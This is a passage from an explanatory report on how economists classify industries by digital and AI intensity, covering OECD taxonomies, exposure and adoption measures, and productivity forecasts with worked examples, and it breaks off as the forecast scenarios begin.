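Peneder sums the value added of his groups, much as BEA does with digital products. ICT producers made up 5.7% of Austria's total value added in 2017, the third-lowest share among 22 countries, while Switzerland's share was over 10%. Intensive users made up 13.2%, and their share had been falling since 2012. Austria lagged mainly in producing the technology, which a list that mixed producers with users would have hidden.

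### What the ranking is for

The OECD offers its groups of industries as a stand-in for digital transformation in statistical work, and as a way to present other figures, such as job growth in more and less digital industries. In its 2019 publication, for instance, it reported that firms in digital-intensive industries charge mark-ups 13% to 16% higher than firms in less digital ones, other things being equal. The OECD states that the ranking is not meant to measure the size of the digital economy. Anderton, Botelho and Reimers use the top group as their "digital sectors" in their productivity study, *Is digitalisation the gamechanger it promised to be for firms productivity growth*.

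Comparing groups of industries requires only a rough ordering. If some industries are in the wrong group, the measured difference between the groups will usually shrink, since each contains some members of the other. A sum of value added is more sensitive to misclassification, because a misplaced industry is counted or left out in full. Wholesale and retail form a single entry in the ranking, as do coke and refined petroleum, but including or excluding wholesale and retail would change the total far more. The total would also depend on the cutoffs, which the OECD set to put equal numbers of industries in each group, regardless of how much of each industry's output depends on digital technology.

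The OECD is less strict in practice than its caution suggests. *Digital-intensive sectors' contribution to value added growth*, an indicator in its online toolkit, adds up the contributions of the high and medium-high groups and presents the total as a proxy for the digital economy's contribution to growth. If these are the groups from the 2018 ranking, as the labels imply, half the industries on the list count as digital, including public administration and the arts. The clothing retailer would contribute its full €30 million whether it took 60% of its orders online or none. If shops did well one year because of warm weather, the indicator would count the extra sales as part of the digital economy's contribution.

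Another limitation is that the ranking's latest figures are from 2013–15, before most firms had bought any AI service. Economists who use it for the 2020s must assume that the order of industries has not changed since then, even though the OECD made two lists because the order changes over time.

### Firms that span industries

Many large firms operate in more than one industry, so the score of any one industry may describe them badly. Mucha and Seppälä found that 67.8% of the 1,000 most valuable listed companies based in the United States in August 2020 were active in more than one industry. The share was 78.6% among another 1,000 companies based in the 11 other countries that the OECD ranking covers.

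Their remedy is to give each firm an average of its industries' scores, weighted by revenue:

DI(X) = Σᵢ SDIᵢ × Rᵢ

Here SDIᵢ is the digital intensity score of industry i and Rᵢ is the share of firm X's revenue that comes from that industry. For example, an engineering company that earns 60% of its revenue from machinery, which scores 0.53, and 40% from IT services, which score 0.82, would score 0.6 × 0.53 + 0.4 × 0.82, or about 0.65. Mucha and Seppälä divide firms into three groups, and the top group starts at 0.568, so this company would count as highly digital. It would be in the middle group if it were classified only by its main activity, machinery.

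Mucha and Seppälä took the firms that break down their revenue by line of business and classified them both by main industry code and by that breakdown. The two methods agreed for 83.8% of the 678 American firms and 82.1% of the 786 others, so about one large firm in six changes group when its side businesses count. In a study that compares "digital" and "non-digital" firms by main industry code, the classification is therefore doubtful for at least that share of firms. The share may be higher, because companies often report several industries as one line of business, and Mucha and Seppälä then had to split the revenue evenly between those industries.

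The revenue method assumes that a firm's IT division works much like the IT industry as a whole. That may be wrong for a division that mostly resells other companies' software, and the OECD's economists found wide variation within industries on many of their indicators. Mucha and Seppälä therefore rate each firm only as low, medium or high and advise against treating the scores as precise. The European Commission avoids the assumption by surveying firms directly. Chiappini and Gaglio describe its index, which counts how many of 12 digital technologies a firm uses and rates ten or more as "very high". In 2020 only about 2% of European firms reached that level, a far smaller group than the nine industries at the top of the OECD's list.

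## How does the OECD decide which industries are AI-intensive?

The data behind the digital ranking end in 2015, so economists need a newer measure to identify AI-dependent industries. The OECD's *A sectoral taxonomy of AI intensity* (2024), by Flavio Calvino, Hélène Dernis, Lea Samek and Antonio Ughi, describes industries by four indicators. AI talent is the share of online job adverts that relate to AI, and AI innovation is the share of patents that do. AI exposure is an estimate of how much AI could affect an industry's tasks. AI adoption is the share of firms that use AI.

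The talent and innovation measures mostly reflect who develops AI, so an industry can rank near the top even if most of its firms do not use AI. Computer and electronics manufacturing is an example.

### Job adverts and patents

The talent indicator shows how many AI specialists an industry is looking for, which can differ a lot from how many it employs. Suppose two insurers each employ 50 AI specialists. One loses ten a year and advertises for replacements, so 5% of its 200 job adverts ask for AI skills. The other keeps all of its specialists, and none of its 190 adverts ask for AI skills. Averaging over an industry evens out some of these differences between firms, but industries that are building AI teams, or cannot keep them, will still look more AI-intensive than industries that built theirs years ago and kept them.

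The indicator misses firms that use AI without specialists. The invented bank could buy an AI assistant for its whole staff without changing its job adverts. The indicator probably also misses adverts for technical jobs, such as ICT engineers, that don't mention AI. *AI, human capital and productivity* (Calvino, 2026) reports that in France ICT engineers were a key driver of the adoption of predictive AI (systems that forecast or classify rather than write text), and not only in ICT services.

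The OECD defines the innovation indicator as the share of AI-related patents, which probably means the share of an industry's own patents that relate to AI, not the industry's share of all AI patents. The two measures can rank industries differently. If car makers file 10,000 patents a year, 500 of them for AI, and telecoms companies file 1,000, 200 of them for AI, then AI makes up a larger share of the telecoms companies' patents (20% against 5%), but the car makers have a larger share of all AI patents.

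Researchers often identify AI patents by the technical codes that patent offices attach to them. For a study of how AI knowledge spreads between countries, the World Trade Organization (WTO) began with codes that the World Intellectual Property Organization links to AI, then added others whose descriptions contain words such as "neural" or "chatbot", after checking them by hand. The WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* (2025) counts any patent application with at least one of these codes. An application for a washing machine with a small neural network in its controller could therefore count as much as one for a new way of training such networks.

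Researchers can assign patents to industries by matching them to companies, as Dernis and colleagues at the OECD did for AI patents and trademarks up to 2019. According to the literature review in *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), they found the activity concentrated in a small number of large firms and countries. A single reorganisation can therefore shift an industry's score, for example when a car maker moves its self-driving team into a software subsidiary.

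Patents also provide little information about firms that buy AI from others, because patent counts cover at most the developers that patent their work. The same review cites French data for 2018 in which firms that developed their own AI were larger and younger, while firms that bought it were better equipped with digital technology.

Calvino presents British data for 2019 that illustrate how much the choice between job adverts and patents matters. Firms with AI patents or other intellectual property are mostly in the ICT sector, as are other firms that mention AI on their websites. Firms that advertise AI jobs are spread more widely across the economy. This contrast is partly due to the method, since the last group seems to include only firms that are in neither of the other two.

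The two indicators give different results for pharmaceuticals, an industry with many AI job adverts but few AI patents. The OECD suggests that drug companies may hire specialists to adapt existing AI tools. Patent classification may also contribute. A company that uses AI to help find a drug will usually want to patent the drug, and the patent office has little reason to attach an AI code to a patent on a molecule.

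### Exposure and adoption

Economists usually calculate exposure to AI from jobs. Seamans (2024) describes an index that he built with Edward Felten and Manav Raj. They used crowdsourced judgements to link ten applications of AI, such as speech recognition and image generation, to 52 human abilities, such as written comprehension and manual dexterity. They then used O*NET, an American government database of occupations, to weight each ability in 800 occupations. Jobs that rely on reading score high because language models do something closely related, while jobs that rely on manual dexterity score low.

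An industry's exposure score is the average of its workers' job scores. If 60% of an industry's staff have jobs that score 0.8 and the other 40% have jobs that score 0.3, the industry scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.6.

For its ranking, the OECD developed a new exposure measure that also accounts for barriers such as cost and regulation, so two industries whose staff do the same tasks can get different scores. For example, a hospital that writes letters about patients faces stricter rules than an advertising agency that writes slogans. Including barriers makes the measure more realistic but less distinct from adoption. A rule that keeps hospitals from using AI lowers both their exposure and their adoption, so it counts twice in a ranking that combines the two. An industry's score should also rise when AI gets cheaper, even if AI can do no more than before.

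Exposure also depends on which kind of AI economists consider. The OECD attributes construction's low intensity to the physical nature of the work. Software might help a builder plan shifts or order materials, but today's AI is unlikely to help pour concrete. Better robots would change that, but a measure built around language models would not reflect the change.

The adoption indicator is the only one of the four that measures actual AI use, but it gives every firm the same weight, regardless of its size or how much it uses AI. Suppose an industry has 90 firms with ten workers each and ten firms with 500 each. If nine of the small firms and five of the large ones use AI, the adoption rate is 14%, but those firms employ 44% of the industry's workers.

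Calvino compares firms within the same industry in 15 countries. Firms with at least 250 workers were more likely to use AI than the smallest firms surveyed, by an estimated 5 percentage points in South Korea to 37 in Belgium. Counting firms therefore understates how much of an industry's activity takes place in firms that use AI, especially where a few very large companies operate beside many small ones.

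In the same estimates, a firm's industry, size and age account for only 4% to 24% of the variation in AI use, depending on the country. Such figures are usually low when the outcome is yes or no, but these still suggest that AI use differs a great deal among firms in the same industry. That is a reason for caution about any list that labels a whole industry AI-intensive.

The next table shows how the four indicators would respond to three choices that the invented bank might make.

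| Indicator | Bank buys an AI assistant for all staff | Bank hires specialists and builds its own | Bank forbids AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI job adverts | No change | Rise | No change |
| AI patents | No change | Rise if the bank patents its work | No change |
| Exposure | No change | No change | No change |
| Adoption | Counts as a user | Counts as a user | Counts as a non-user |

If every bank bought an assistant tomorrow, only one of the four indicators would register it.

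### Which industries come out on top

IT services, media and telecoms rank highly on all four indicators, and the OECD also singles out scientific research as AI-intensive. Pharmaceuticals, with many AI job adverts but few AI patents, are in the middle group. Computer and electronics manufacturers score well on patents, job adverts and exposure but do not yet use AI widely. The OECD thinks they may have trouble fitting AI into their older automation systems.

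Transport equipment is in the top digital group, but the OECD describes its AI patenting and exposure as relatively low. Elsewhere in the same article, the OECD gives the industry similar, medium scores on all the indicators, so "relatively low" probably means low for such a digital industry.

The WTO prints the ranking as a list of 25 industries in three groups. It credits the list to the 2024 work by Calvino and colleagues, so the list does not independently confirm the ranking. The table compares the list with the 2018 digital ranking.

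| Digital group | High AI intensity | Medium AI intensity | Low AI intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Telecoms; IT services; finance and insurance; legal, accounting and similar services; scientific research | Transport equipment; advertising and other business services; administrative and support services | None |
| Medium-high | Media; computers and electronics | Wholesale and retail; machinery; electrical equipment; furniture and other manufacturing | Wood, paper and printing |
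| Medium-low | None | Chemicals; pharmaceuticals | Textiles and clothing; rubber and plastics; metals |
| Low | None | Transport and storage; real estate | Food and drink; construction; hotels and restaurants |

The AI and digital rankings agree fairly well at the extremes. No industry from the lower half of the digital ranking reaches the top AI group, and none from the top digital group falls to the bottom AI group. Otherwise, the rankings differ considerably. Robots probably helped put transport equipment in the top digital group, but the AI ranking has no robot indicator. Real estate moves the other way, from the second-lowest digital score to the middle AI group. One likely reason is that property companies invest mostly in buildings, which lowers their digital score, whereas the AI indicators don't include investment.

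Using the top digital group as a stand-in for AI-intensive industries would select eight of the 25 industries. Five of them are among the seven most AI-intensive, and three are only moderately AI-intensive. The group leaves out the other two of the seven, media and electronics. The top two digital groups together include all seven, but also eight other industries, such as paper mills. These extra industries would distort an estimate most if it summed value added across industries, because they include wholesale and retail.

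The OECD reasonably concludes that digitally advanced industries do not automatically lead in AI, but part of the difference between its digital and AI rankings comes from the choice of indicators. The digital ranking is based on what industries invest in, buy and sell online, while half of the AI indicators measure who develops the technology. Some industries may rank differently only because the OECD measured something else.

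The WTO's list also leaves out 11 of the 36 industries in the digital ranking, including farming, mining, energy, education, health care and public administration. A researcher who adds up only the listed industries will miss any AI use in schools and hospitals.

The WTO also uses other selections in the same report. Its index of how open countries are to trade in AI covers services that provide AI, supply inputs to it or are important places to apply it: telecoms, audio-visual services, computer services, and professional services such as engineering and research. The index leaves out finance, which is in the OECD's top group. Bekkers (2026) describes a third approach, used for the WTO's productivity projections. Expected gains vary by occupation according to the index by Felten, Raj and Seamans, and WTO economists then convert them to gains by industry.

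### Does exposure predict use?

Economists can calculate AI exposure for any industry if they know its mix of jobs, which makes exposure a tempting substitute for data on AI use. Falck and Roehe, economists at the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, compared exposure with German firms' reports of their own AI use.

The OECD took its main exposure scores from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who classified the tasks in O*NET by whether a large language model could at least halve the time a person needs for them without loss of quality. Tasks that would need extra software built on the model count for half. If an occupation has 20 tasks, and a model could speed up four by itself and six with extra software, its exposure is (4 + 6 × 0.5) ÷ 20, or 35%.

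Falck and Roehe then used the EU Labour Force Survey for 2018, which records people's occupations and industries, to calculate exposure by industry in Germany, France, Italy and Spain. Information and communication had the highest exposure in all four countries, and finance and professional services also had high exposure. Manufacturing, construction, and hotels and restaurants had much less, and farming had the least. In Germany, more than 80% of the workers in the three most exposed industries had jobs that consisted mainly of mental work.

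The order of industries was very similar in the four countries, but partly because of the method. The scores describe American jobs, and Falck and Roehe assume that a Spanish bookkeeper does the same tasks as an American one. Banks in Spain and Germany can therefore differ in exposure only if they employ a different mix of occupations.

The figures on use come from a Bundesbank survey in the second quarter of 2024. More than 40% of German firms either used AI, if only as an experiment, or planned to do so by the end of the year. Across industries, this share was strongly correlated with exposure. That is decent evidence that exposure ranks industries roughly correctly, but weaker evidence of how much more AI one industry uses than another, because the share counts a firm planning a trial the same as one that had reorganised its work around AI. Only 3% of German firms used AI comprehensively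 in 2024. The correlation also does not establish the cause, since industries with many office workers may simply be quicker to buy any new software.

Falck and Roehe then examined which skills the link depends on, using a second index, by Raphael Auer and colleagues, that ranks the cognitive skills of each occupation by importance. The top third are core skills and the rest are side skills. For a lawyer, legal reasoning might be a core skill and scheduling meetings a side skill. AI use was considerably more closely correlated with the exposure of side skills than of core skills.

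Falck and Roehe take this as a sign that AI was supporting workers more than replacing them. U.S. Census Bureau figures cited in Goldschlag's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* fit this reading. Among firms that use AI, 44% use it to augment their workers and 10% use it to replace tasks. But firms might also start with side tasks, where mistakes do less harm, and move on to core tasks later. Falck and Roehe expect core skills to become much more exposed as AI improves, and AI has improved a great deal since their 2024 survey.

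Industries rank in a similar order by AI use in America, with some differences. *The emerging AI 'revolution tranquille' in America* (2025) uses Census Bureau survey data and finds the highest use in information technology, professional services, real estate, finance, and arts and entertainment. Three of these five are also among the most exposed industries in Europe. Real estate is only in the middle group of the OECD's ranking, and the WTO's list does not include arts and entertainment.

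Older American data show the risk of relying on a single exposure index. Goldschlag reports that in the Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey, AI use was more common in information, professional services, manufacturing and health care. Manufacturing has low exposure to language models, but the survey's early waves, from 2018 and 2019, predate ChatGPT and asked about technologies such as machine vision, which a factory can use to spot faulty parts. An index built around language models captures little of that kind of AI use.

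Exposure is also only one of several influences on AI use. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, studied 24 industries in 15 EU countries from 2021 to 2025, using a Eurostat survey of firms with at least ten workers. After allowing for each country's and each industry's usual level of adoption, they found that adoption was lower where more firms reported a poor fit with AI, for example because they lacked data or expertise or had incompatible systems. It was higher where firms had invested in ICT training and in the way they organise work.

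Regulation and the age of the workforce also mattered. In industries with high staff turnover, strict hiring and firing rules were associated with lower adoption. Adoption was highest where workers aged 25 to 49 predominated, although age made less difference in industries with high AI exposure. So two industries with equally exposed jobs can differ in adoption for reasons unrelated to their tasks. Cette and colleagues are cautious about inferring cause and effect, since firms that use more AI may also notice more of its obstacles, such as a shortage of skilled staff.

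### What counts as using AI

In November 2025 the Census Bureau broadened a question in its biweekly Business Trends and Outlook Survey of American firms, from whether a firm used AI in producing goods or services to whether it used AI in any business function. According to Goldschlag, the share of firms that said yes rose from 10% to 17%. A forecast that multiplies exposure by adoption would rise by 70% if it used the second figure instead of the first, even though firms' use of AI had not changed.

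The Bundesbank figures differ even more, depending on how much use a firm needs to qualify.

| Survey | Firms covered | What counts | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, September 2025 | Businesses with employees | AI in producing goods or services | About 10% |
| US Census Bureau, February 2026 | Businesses with employees | AI in any business function | 18% |
| Bundesbank, spring 2024 | German firms | Any use, including experiments and plans for that year | Over 40% |
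| Bundesbank, 2024 | German firms | Comprehensive use only | 3% |
| OECD, 2025 or latest year | Firms with ten or more workers, without financial services | Use in national ICT surveys | About 20% |

The last row comes from the OECD's *AI has a transformative impact on businesses, work and digital societies*, which puts the share at around 7% in 2021. The OECD published its ranking at the end of 2024, so the ranking doesn't cover the latest part of this increase. The cross-country series also leaves out financial services, one of the seven industries in the top AI group.

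A broader survey question may change how industries rank as well as the measured level of AI use. A builder who uses AI to write invoices would probably have answered no to the old American question and yes to the new one, while a software company that writes code with AI would have answered yes to both. The new wording should therefore raise measured use more in industries that use AI mainly for administrative work, and narrow the gap between them and the leading industries.

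Surveys miss some AI use however the questions are worded. Goldschlag points out that AI may be built into specialised software without users knowing, and that workers may use it informally. The Annual Business Survey has detailed questions, but its results are published about two years late. The fortnightly survey is quicker, but only 10% to 15% of the firms contacted respond.

Statisticians are starting to measure how heavily firms use AI as well as whether they use it. Cette and colleagues separately count firms that use any AI and firms that use at least three types. The Census Bureau's Annual Integrated Economic Survey for 2025 is due to ask firms how much they spend on AI technologies. Spending would be a better guide to an industry's dependence on AI than a yes-or-no answer, though it would still be hard to capture the use of free tools and AI bundled into other software.

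### A newer measure of exposure

In May 2026 the OECD published another exposure measure, this time for occupations. It rates how close AI is to having all the capabilities a job requires by comparing the level the job requires in nine areas with the level AI has reached. A smaller gap means higher exposure. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* lists the areas, which range from language, problem-solving and social interaction to vision and handling objects.

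An OECD chapter from before the measure existed describes how this could work. Experts on a sample of jobs would judge which capability levels each job requires. Researchers would then use AI and statistical methods to extend these judgements to the roughly 900 occupations in O*NET. An occupation's total gap appears to be the sum of AI's shortfalls across the capabilities it requires. For example, if a job requires level 4 in language and level 5 in social interaction, and AI is at level 3 in both and meets every other requirement, the gap would be 1 + 2, or 3.

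Office and administrative support jobs are closest to AI, with a gap of 0.8, according to InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks but LPL's chief economist sees potential* (2026). The gap is 2.0 for production jobs, 2.5 for food preparation and serving, and 2.6 for sales. Legal and teaching jobs, at 5.8, and community and social service jobs, at 6.4, are among the least exposed, as are chief executives.

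An earlier OECD measure, which extended the index by Felten, Raj and Seamans to 22 countries, gave almost the opposite result for some of these jobs. The OECD reports that chief executives, managers and IT professionals were among the most exposed, and cleaners and food preparation assistants among the least. The older measure scores a job by how much it relies on abilities in which AI has progressed, and chief executives rely heavily on language. The newer one scores a job by whether AI has reached the level the job requires, and chief executives need judgement and social skills that AI lacks, at least on the OECD's ratings.

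The switch could reorder industries too. If half of a law firm's staff are lawyers, with a gap of 5.8, and half are office staff, with a gap of 0.8, the firm's average gap is 3.3. A restaurant with only cooks and waiters has an average gap of 2.5, so it is closer to AI than the law firm. In the 2024 ranking, legal services are in the top group and restaurants in the bottom one. Exposure is only one of that ranking's four indicators, so replacing it would not reverse the whole ranking, but industries near the boundary between two groups could well move.

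Data on actual use raise some doubt about how well the 2026 measure shows which industries use AI. The Technology Policy Institute's *Measuring AI Intensity by Occupation* cites a report by the AI company Anthropic, in which more than a third of the use of its Claude models was for computer and mathematical tasks. Claude may be especially popular with programmers, but that is still a large share. InvestmentNews reports that, by the OECD's measure, exposure would spread to computer and mathematical jobs only if AI's cognitive capabilities rose by one level. People evidently use AI a great deal in jobs that it cannot yet do alone.

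AI may already have reached that next level. The OECD (2025) finalised its published ratings of AI capabilities in November 2024. If the 2026 measure uses them unchanged, it compares today's jobs with AI systems that are two years old. A one-level rise would also extend exposure to business and finance jobs and parts of management, which would move the industries that employ these workers up the exposure ranking.

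## How do exposure and adoption become a productivity forecast?

Economists multiply exposure by adoption to estimate how much of an industry's work AI will change, then multiply that by the productivity gain on the work. They take this gain from experiments on single tasks, such as answering a customer's question, so the result is called a micro-to-macro forecast.

### Acemoglu's calculation

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, did the calculation for the American economy as a whole. He relied on Hulten's theorem, a result by the economist Charles Hulten. In plain terms, when some tasks become cheaper to carry out, the economy's TFP rises by the saving times those tasks' share of GDP:

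TFP gain = share of GDP in affected tasks × average cost saving

Suppose an economy with a GDP of €10,000 spends €460 on tasks that AI helps with, and AI cuts their cost by 14.4%. That frees €66 worth of labour and equipment for other uses, so the economy can produce about 0.66% more. This calculation uses Hulten's theorem, which works well for small savings but less well for large ones, because large savings also change prices and what people buy.

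This example uses Acemoglu's proportions. He started from the exposure ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, in which 19.9% of tasks, weighted by pay, are exposed to AI. He then assumed that within ten years firms would find AI profitable for 23% of those tasks, a figure from a study of computer vision by Maja Svanberg and colleagues. The profitable tasks make up 4.6% of the economy. He estimated that AI would save 27% of labour costs on these tasks, the average of results from experiments in customer service (14%) and professional writing (40%). Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so the saving on their total cost is 14.4%.

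With these inputs, AI raises TFP by at most 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu thinks this is probably too high. The experiments covered tasks that AI learns easily because success is simple to judge. AI should help less with tasks where the right answer depends on context, such as finding the cause of a persistent cough. Allowing for these harder tasks brings his estimate below 0.53%.

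### The OECD's version

Three economists in the OECD's Economics Department kept the multiplication but did it separately for each industry. In 2024 Filippucci, Gal and Schief, in *Miracle or Myth?*, used this formula for industry i:

gainᵢ = task-level gain × exposureᵢ × adoptionᵢ

If AI can speed up half of an industry's tasks, 40% of its firms use AI, and the task-level gain is 30%, the industry's TFP rises by 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 6%, over ten years.

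The formula treats the share of firms using AI as if it were a share of work, which assumes that these firms apply AI to every exposed task and that other firms apply it to none. *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that adds international trade, acknowledges that the ideal measure would be how intensively firms use AI across all exposed tasks. No statistical office collects that data, so the paper counts only firms that use AI regularly in their core business. In Europe, about 3% of firms did so in 2024, while 14% used AI in any way.

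### Where the 30% comes from

The OECD's economists have assumed a task-level gain of 30% in all their main scenarios. They first justified it as the average of the three most precisely estimated effects in the research. Filippucci, Gal and Schief's *Supplemental Appendix to “Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI”*, which accompanies a 2026 paper, instead reviews seven studies:

| Work | Participants | Period | Reported gain | Extra output per hour |
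|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Call-centre staff, mostly in the Philippines | 2020–21 | 15% more output | 15% |
| Coding | Developers from the US firm Upwork | 2022 | 56% less time | 126% |
| Professional writing | American graduates | 2022 | 40% less time | 67% |
| Business consulting | American consultants | 2023 | 39% better answers | 39% |
| Email writing | Working-age people in Britain | 2023 | 29% less time | 41% |
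| Coding | Staff at Microsoft, Accenture and a third firm | 2022–23 | 26% more output | 26% |
| Coding | Staff at Ant Group, China | 2023 | 53% more output, in logarithms | 70% |

The reported gains average 37%, or 31% without the three coding studies. This average mixes time savings with increases in output. Saving 40% of the time on a task raises output per hour by 67%, since 1 ÷ (1 − 0.4) is 1.67. Converting the time savings to output raises the average of the seven gains to about 55% (the appendix gives 57%), and the average of the four outside coding to 41%. Filippucci and colleagues therefore regard 30% as cautious.

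They have a good case on the arithmetic. The tools have also improved a great deal since the experiments, which all ended by 2023. But the consulting result measures the quality of answers on a task chosen to be within AI's abilities, and the forecast extends these gains to thousands of untested tasks. Firms may also struggle to repeat experimental gains in daily work. The trade paper cites evidence that many companies try AI but few get past pilot projects, although ten years gives them time to learn.

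Acemoglu counts the gain as a saving on labour alone, whereas Filippucci and colleagues at the OECD count it as a gain in TFP, arguing that a worker who finishes sooner also frees the computer and the office space. Applying a 30% TFP gain to Acemoglu's 4.6% of the economy would give 1.4% over ten years, about twice his result. Counting the gain as TFP seems reasonable if the firm uses the freed computer and space for more work, but less so if it leaves them idle.

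### Projecting adoption

Forecasters also have to guess how many firms will use AI in ten years. The OECD's economists base their guess on earlier technologies. About 23% of American firms used electricity ten years after the arrival of a practical electric motor, and about 40% used computers or the internet at the same stage. The 2024 forecast uses 23% for slow adoption and 40% for fast adoption. Acemoglu also uses 23%, but for the share of exposed tasks worth automating, so the match is a coincidence. Later papers add a faster path based on mobile phones, which reached about 60% after ten years. That figure is a share of people because there are no figures for firms.

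The later papers also assume that adoption follows the same S-shaped curve in every country, slow at first and then faster, with some countries further along it than others. Suppose 6% of firms use AI in one country and 2% in another, and the leading country reaches 40% in ten years. On a standard curve that levels off at 100%, the other country reaches about 18%. The gap grows from 4 percentage points to 22, so a small error in measuring adoption today can become a large error in the forecast.

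AI adoption in the European Union and the United States rose by about half between 2024 and 2025, according to official figures. At that pace, adoption would reach about 60% in ten years. The trade paper still uses the 40% path for its central scenario, based on the expectation that firms will need major investments in data, skills and reorganisation before AI reaches their core work.

### The AI-intensity ranking plays no part

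The OECD's forecasts do not use its 2024 ranking of industries by AI intensity, and their formula has no term for AI intensity. The trade paper by Filippucci and colleagues takes task-level gains from experiments, exposure from the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues combined with employment by occupation, and adoption from official surveys. The ranking is also missing from the references of Filippucci and colleagues' 2024 article on *Miracle or Myth?*. The first forecast and the ranking are easy to confuse because RePEc lists them as numbers 29 and 30 in the same series of OECD papers, but they have different authors.

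The ranking and the forecasts both use exposure and adoption, but only the exposure measure that the OECD built for the ranking accounts for barriers to using AI. The forecasts do not use the ranking's other two indicators, AI job adverts and AI patents, for any industry. The closest equivalent is in the trade paper, which uses digital infrastructure, skills and capacity for innovation to estimate adoption in countries without comparable surveys. If the OECD moved pharmaceuticals from the middle AI group to the top one, its productivity forecasts would not change.

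The forecasts add up the gains of all industries, weighted by size, so they also do not depend on a cutoff between AI-dependent and other industries. A small error in one industry's exposure therefore causes only a small error in the total. In two of the three main scenarios in the 2024 forecast, adoption is the same in every industry, so exposure alone determines which industries gain most.

The forecasts also exclude productivity gains in making AI. The trade paper covers only the use of AI to produce other goods and services, unlike BEA's planned statistics on AI production.

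### An economy with three industries

An invented economy without purchases between industries shows how the total comes about. The task-level gain is 30%.

| Industry | Share of GDP | Exposure | Adoption | Gain in the industry | Contribution to GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge services | 30% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 7.2% | 2.16% |
| Manufacturing | 20% | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.8% | 0.36% |
| The rest | 50% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6% | 0.30% |
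| Total | 100% | | | | 2.82% |

AI raises TFP by about 2.8% over ten years, or 0.28 percentage points a year, and knowledge services account for about three-quarters of that. Acemoglu's formula gives the same answer. AI affects 9.4% of GDP (0.3 × 0.24 + 0.2 × 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.02), and 30% of that is 2.82%.

Forecasting from national averages would give a smaller gain. Average exposure here is 0.34 and average adoption is 0.21, so the formula would give 0.3 × 0.34 × 0.21, or 2.1%. The industry-by-industry forecast is higher because adoption is highest in the industry with the most exposed tasks. Assuming the same adoption rate everywhere will therefore underestimate the gain if more exposed industries adopt AI sooner, as the surveys suggest they do.

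### Purchases between industries

Real industries buy from one another. When AI makes software companies more productive, software becomes cheaper, and so does running a bank that buys it. The OECD's economists account for this with a general-equilibrium model, which works out prices, purchases and jobs in all industries together, and they fit it to national input-output tables. Their slides give the result as:

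TFP gain = Σᵢ λᵢ × gainᵢ + Baumol effect

Here λᵢ is the industry's sales divided by GDP, known as its Domar weight. The weights add up to more than 1 because sales include the value of inputs, which are also counted in their suppliers' sales. The invented bank, for example, sells €100 million of output but has value added of €60 million. If all banks were like it and made up 3% of GDP by value added, their Domar weight would be 5%. A 7.2% gain in banking would then raise the economy's TFP by 0.36%. Weighting by value added instead would give 0.22%.

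The larger figure is correct only if the 7.2% applies to the bank's whole output, including purchased inputs. But exposure describes the tasks of the bank's own staff. If AI saves 7.2% of the €60 million of value that the bank adds itself, it saves €4.3 million, or 4.3% of output. Multiplying that by the 5% weight gives 0.22% again, so the extra gain disappears. The slides apply the gain to total output, so the OECD's forecasts seem to include the larger effect. This generous choice partly offsets the cautious 30%.

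### When spending shifts to slow-improving industries

Industries with fast productivity growth often shrink as a share of GDP, because their prices fall and buyers do not increase their purchases enough to offset the drop. Industries that improve slowly then make up a larger share of the economy and slow its growth. This is called the Baumol effect, after the economist William Baumol, who studied it in the 1960s. In American computer and electronics manufacturing, TFP rose by around 800% between 1995 and 2007, but the industry's share of value added fell from 2.2% to 1.7%.

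The size of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch to a product that has become relatively cheaper. At an elasticity of 1, an industry's share of spending stays the same when its price falls. Below 1 the share shrinks, and above 1 it grows.

If knowledge services, still 30% of GDP, double their productivity while the other 70% of the economy does not improve, GDP rises by 23% at an elasticity of 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, it rises by 20% if workers can move between industries and by 18% if they cannot. These figures follow from the simplified model in the OECD appendix.

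It may seem odd that letting workers leave the industry that has improved most makes the economy more productive. To explain this, Filippucci and colleagues divide the growth in aggregate labour productivity into three parts:

growth = Σⱼ sⱼ gⱼ + Σⱼ Δwⱼ (LPⱼ / LP₀) + Σⱼ wⱼ Δpⱼ (LPⱼ / LP₀)

The first sum is growth within industries, where sⱼ is industry j's initial share of GDP and gⱼ its own productivity growth. The second is the effect of workers changing industries, where Δwⱼ is the change in the industry's share of employment. The last is the effect of relative prices, where wⱼ is the industry's new share of employment and Δpⱼ the change in its relative price. LPⱼ is the industry's new labour productivity, and LP₀ is the economy's at the start. In the invented economy, with an elasticity of 0.5, the parts are:

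| Percentage points of growth | Workers can move | Workers cannot move |
|---|---|---|
| Growth within industries | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Workers changing industries | −6.7 | 0 |
| Changes in relative prices | −3.1 | −12.4 |
| Total | 20.2 | 17.6 |

If workers have to stay where they are, knowledge services produce twice as much as before, and their prices must fall a long way for all of it to sell. Their share of GDP drops from 30% to 18%, compared with 23% if some workers can move. When workers move, the economy can produce more of the things that have not become easier to make, such as meals and buildings. Economists who leave out prices see only the first two rows and may wrongly conclude that the movement of workers caused the loss.

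The Baumol effect hardly matters for gains as small as those in the three-industry economy. Even with an elasticity of 0.5 and no movement of workers, it lowers the total gain only from 2.8% to 2.7%.

The OECD's economists found much the same pattern in the full model. In their 2024 paper, they tested a scenario in which productivity doubles in a few of the most exposed industries (three according to the slides, four according to the 2024 article), the elasticity is well below 1, and labour and capital do not move. The Baumol effect cut the aggregate gain by a third, according to Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024), in *The Economic productivity gains through artificial intelligence*. When they assumed instead that AI combined with robots would also help with manual work, the effect vanished because the gains were spread across the economy.

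### The forecasts

The OECD forecast in 2024 that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to American TFP growth over the next decade, or 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth. The labour productivity figure is higher because firms that become more productive also invest more. If capital earns a third of value added, as in the invented bank, labour productivity eventually rises 1 ÷ (1 − ⅓) = 1.5 times as much as TFP.

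The range comes from three main scenarios, all with a 30% task-level gain:

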